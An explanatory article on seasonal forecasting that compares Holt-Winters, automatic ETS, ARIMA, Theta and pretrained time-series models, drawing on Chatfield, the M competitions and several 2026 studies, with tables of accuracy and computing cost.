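In several of the series, when one forecast was too low, the next tended to be too low as well. Chatfield measured this tendency by r, the correlation between each one-step error and the next in the fitting period. Where r exceeded about 2/√N for N observations, or 0.19 for nine years of monthly data, he judged it too large to be chance and added r times the latest error to the next forecast. Taylor later applied the same correction to electricity demand.

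Five of the seven series passed the threshold. The correction lowered the mean squared error by 23% on average for four of them and raised it by 2% for the fifth, television licences. A forecaster could not have known beforehand which series the correction would make worse, so the average reduction over all five, about 18%, is a fairer estimate of the gain.

In monthly series like these, the correction helps mainly at short horizons. With r = 0.4, it adds 40% of the latest error to next month's forecast but only 6% to the forecast three months ahead.

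### What seven chosen series can show

These series were chosen because Holt-Winters had done much worse than Box-Jenkins on them, so they exaggerate its usual disadvantage. They still help explain its poor results, whose causes included an unnecessary seasonal pattern, a limit on α and correlated errors, all of which are easy to fix. The sample cannot show how common such faults are. It also cannot show which method would be more accurate overall if both received the same care, because Chatfield did not revise the Box-Jenkins forecasts for the series on which Box-Jenkins had done worse.

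Beyond the seven series, he recommended Holt-Winters with some human judgement when trend and seasonality dominate, because Box-Jenkins takes much more work and rarely gives a much better fit. He thought Box-Jenkins worth trying when random variation is large. He recommended neither method for a series with sudden breaks. He once refused to forecast a life insurer's new policies, which had jumped after a sales drive, and suggested informed guesswork instead.

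### The M competitions

The forecasting competitions organised by Spyros Makridakis reduced the problem of selection by testing many methods on the same large set of series. The Theta method won the M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000. Theta removes a fixed seasonal pattern, then averages a straight trend line and a forecast from simple exponential smoothing. The M4 competition followed in 2018 and compared 61 methods on 100,000 series.

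A hybrid method by Slawek Smyl won the M4 forecasting competition. It updates a level and multiplicative seasonal factors for each series with equations like those of Holt-Winters, but replaces the trend with a neural network trained on thousands of series. The network can learn from them how growth usually continues, while Holt-Winters estimates the trend from a single series.

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, scored the leading M4 entries and several standard methods on 1,000 of the monthly M4 series, each with at least ten years of history. The overall score in the table averages two ratios, one for the MASE and one for a symmetric percentage error. Each ratio divides a method's error by that of a naive forecast made on seasonally adjusted data, so a score below 1 means the method was more accurate overall than the naive forecast.

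| Method | Overall score | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Combination weighted by features of the series (second in M4) | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| Hybrid of smoothing and neural network (first in M4) | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| Average of Theta, automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 0.939 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| Average of three smoothing methods on seasonally adjusted data | 0.911 | 0.982 |
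| Theta | 0.926 | 1.006 |
| Naive on seasonally adjusted data | 1.000 | 1.092 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 |

Automatic ETS had a MASE 26% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the winning hybrid's was only another 6% lower. Averaging the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts was more accurate than using any of the three alone, presumably because their errors partly cancelled. A firm that already runs Holt-Winters can try averaging its forecasts with those of one or two other methods.

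### A pretrained model on simulated data

Since M4, researchers have trained large neural networks on huge collections of series and applied them to new series without further training. One of these, Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. Public data are a poor test of such models because their training data may have included them. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never appeared in any model's training data.

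They therefore simulated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, each 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations long, and forecast the next 12 values. One process, D5, is ETS(A,A,A), the model behind the additive form. In the notation of the updating equations, its parameters are α = 0.3, β = 0.033 and γ = 0.286. Each D5 series starts at a level of 100, with a trend of 0.2 a month, seasonal swings of 10 in either direction and noise with a standard deviation of 2.

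The table gives the average MASE across 200 series of each length, scaled by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Automatic ETS appears twice because Ebrahim and colleagues ran it in two programs.

| Months of data | 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Automatic ETS, Python | 3.03 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Automatic ETS, R | 3.30 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
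| Automatic ARIMA, Python | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Theta | 3.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 2.47 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With four or more years of data, automatic ETS in R had 6% to 9% lower error than TimesFM-3. The Python version's lead disappeared at 96 months. The standard errors are around 3% to 4%, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance. The classical methods had the advantage of being given the season length, which TimesFM-3 had to infer from the data.

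ARIMA did as well as ETS on data from an ETS model. That model's exact ARIMA equivalent uses 13 past errors, but with these parameters a much shorter model comes close. The exact coefficients are −0.69 for the error one month back, 0.01 for each error from 2 to 11 months back, −0.79 for 12 months and 0.50 for 13 months. A standard seasonal ARIMA model with two parameters can match the coefficients at 1 and 12 months, and gives 0.69 × 0.79 = 0.55 at 13 months. With 48 months of data, automatic ARIMA chose this form more often than any other.

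### Why two cycles defeated the automatic methods

With 24 months of data, automatic ETS had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, although the right model was among its options. For all 200 series, it selected simple exponential smoothing, with either additive or multiplicative errors. This method has no trend or seasonal component, so the forecasts were flat.

The cause lies in how the program selects a model. It uses AICc, a version of the AIC for small samples that adds a further penalty of

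2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where k is the number of fitted quantities and n the number of observations. Simple exponential smoothing has k = 3, counting the error variance, and its total penalty at 24 months is about 7. A seasonal model without a trend has k = 15 and a penalty of 90. The seasonal model therefore wins only if it reduces the mean squared error by about 97%. At 48 months, a reduction of 55% is enough, and automatic ETS then chose a seasonal model for all 200 series.

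Automatic ARIMA also chose no seasonal models at 24 months, but its error was half that of ETS. The simulated season starts as a smooth wave, which an ARIMA model can partly follow from the last few values. Those values would not have helped in this way for a product that sells only in December.

Automatic ETS did less badly on real series. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the 1,000 M4 series to their last 24 months, automatic ETS had a MASE of 1.13, compared with 1.31 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.05 for TimesFM-3. Many of those series probably have weaker seasonal patterns than D5, so ignoring the season adds less error.

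### Results beyond the Holt-Winters model

Across all nine processes and four lengths, the error of TimesFM-3 was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while the error of automatic ETS was as much as 3.50 times that of the best method. A firm that cannot check each series might value TimesFM-3's consistency more than the best accuracy on some of them.

Another simulated process had a seasonal pattern that drifted over time. Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, so its MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 months of data to 4.16 with 200. Automatic ETS, which can update its seasonal indices, had a MASE of about 1.1 at 200 months. At 96 months, however, the Python version had a MASE of 2.41 and the R version 1.04 on the same series, because the Python version's fitted seasonal smoothing parameter (γ) was close to zero and its indices hardly moved. When the fitted γ is near zero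 but the seasonal pattern is visibly changing, a forecaster should try a different starting point for the parameter search.

TimesFM-3 was no longer consistent at long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps and included series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3 predicted that these series would fall to 128 on average, but they stayed level.

They also tested the methods on 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 0.54, automatic ETS 0.57, TimesFM-3 0.61 and the seasonal naive forecast 0.90. The differences among the first three were not statistically significant.

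### Automatic ETS is not Holt-Winters

None of these figures measures Holt-Winters directly. A user who chooses Holt-Winters fixes the form in advance, with a trend and a season whatever the data look like, while automatic ETS may leave out either one, damp the trend, or change from an additive to a multiplicative season. Even at 48 months, automatic ETS chose the true ETS(A,A,A) model for only 40 of the 200 D5 series. The MASE of 3.03 at 24 months is the error of simple exponential smoothing on seasonal data. The good result on M4 can't be credited to Holt-Winters either, because the program could choose a different model for each series.

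A fixed Holt-Winters method keeps its seasonal indices with two cycles of data, but it has its own weakness. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026) tested one on 2,807 weekly series from the German electricity transmission network in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*. The series record disturbances such as voltage distortion and flicker, many of which vary with the time of year. Each method had 105 weeks of data, just over two cycles, and forecast the next 36 weeks. The paper reports symmetric percentage errors, which divide each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

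| Method | Average error | Share of series on which it beat seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition with ARIMA | 17.6% | 72% |
| Decomposition with simple smoothing | 18.4% | 66% |
| Seasonal naive | 18.8% | – |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 18.9% | 58% |
| Decomposition with Holt's trend method | 20.4% | 55% |
| Holt-Winters | 23.9% | 38% |

Holt-Winters came last of the eight methods tested. The trend probably accounts for part of its error, since replacing simple smoothing with Holt's method, which adds a trend, raised the error of the decomposition forecasts by two percentage points. With two years of data, the trend estimate depends on little more than the difference between the two years, and the forecast extends it for another 36 weeks. Gardner's argument for damping the trend applies here, but Feistel and colleagues did not test a damped version.

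Some of the series would have been hard for any method to forecast. At one site, a power plant switched on and off according to market prices, so the current jumped between levels at random.

### Thirty public datasets

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much data a classical method needs to match a pretrained one. Using 30 public datasets on subjects such as electricity, traffic, tourism and disease, they compared six versions of three pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama) with automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA, the seasonal naive forecast and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained the classical methods on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the available training data.

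The best pretrained model was more accurate than the classical methods at every training size on 16 datasets, although two of these had series so short that the comparison could only use the full training data. A classical method needed 5% of the training data or less to catch up on six datasets, and at least 20% on the other eight. On two of those eight, the pretrained model was ahead again with the full data.

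Automatic ETS was the best classical method on six datasets and beat every pretrained model on three of them. On hospital data, its MASE was 0.83 against 1.22. On a set of US economic series and a river flow series, its margins were 7% and 1% respectively. The seasonal naive forecast was the best classical method on seven datasets.

The test put ETS at a disadvantage. To keep the computation manageable, Jerome and Simon limited its season length to 24 periods and fitted it on at most the latest 200 observations, while Chronos-Bolt could use up to 2,048. The 24-period limit was too short for weekly cases of influenza-like illness, which need a season of 52 weeks, and for 15-minute electricity data, where it covered six hours instead of a day. The results therefore do not show how a Holt-Winters method with the right season length would have done, or how the double seasonal method would have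 done on electricity demand.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of datasets suggests. Where a dataset contained many series, Jerome and Simon averaged a sample of them into one, so the comparison uses 30 series with up to five forecast periods each. Averaging removes much of the noise that firms face when forecasting single products. The pretrained models may also have been trained on some of these public series.

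Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model for seasonal series with fewer than 700 observations. Ten datasets fit this description. With less than 20% of the history, the classical methods were less accurate than the pretrained models on four of them and had too little data to run on the other six. With more history, the classical methods became more accurate on five of the ten. Training the pretrained models further on the user's own data rarely helped, and it raised the error on one short series by 52%.

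### A comparison to disregard

*A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* reports that neural networks clearly beat additive Holt-Winters and ARIMA at forecasting monthly influenza cases in 2023. Its main error figures are not comparable, because the networks' errors were calculated on data rescaled to between 0 and 1, while those for Holt-Winters and ARIMA are in numbers of cases.

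The mean squared error reported for Holt-Winters, 1.28 trillion, cannot be right. It would mean the forecasts were typically off by more than a million cases a month, but no month in the data had more than 151,234 cases. The published level, trend and seasonal indices give forecasts of between about 25,000 and 61,000 cases a month for the next 12 months.

### Cost, data and explanation

Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. The last column shows these times scaled up to a firm with 50,000 products.

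| Method | Time per series | Time for 50,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, one processor core | 2.8 ms | 2 minutes |
| Automatic ETS, one core | 107 ms | 1.5 hours |
| Automatic ARIMA, one core | 2,370 ms | 33 hours |
| TimesFM-3, ordinary processor | 47 ms | 39 minutes |
| TimesFM-3, consumer graphics card | 25 ms | 21 minutes |

The pretrained model is therefore faster than automatic ETS and does not need a graphics card, although it used 12 threads on the ordinary processor. Most of the running time for ETS goes into fitting and comparing many models. A Holt-Winters program that reuses its fitted parameters needs only a few arithmetic operations for each new observation. Its stored values for 50,000 monthly series take up about 6 megabytes, while TimesFM-3 uses 1.3 gigabytes of memory however many series it forecasts.

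The methods also need different amounts of history. Chatfield put the minimum for Box-Jenkins at about 50 observations, or four years of monthly data. Holt-Winters can start with two years, but its trend estimate can then be poor, as in the German network data. A pretrained model needs no training on the user's series, and its advantage was largest where the history was short.

None of these studies measured how easily people understand the forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that when TimesFM-3 forecasts badly, the user has nothing to inspect. A planner who doubts a Holt-Winters forecast can check the level, trend and seasonal index separately and correct the one that is wrong. A business may have to rule out TimesFM-3 regardless of its accuracy, because Google released the model for non-commercial use only. The licences for the previous version, TimesFM-2.5, and for the Chronos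 models allow commercial use.
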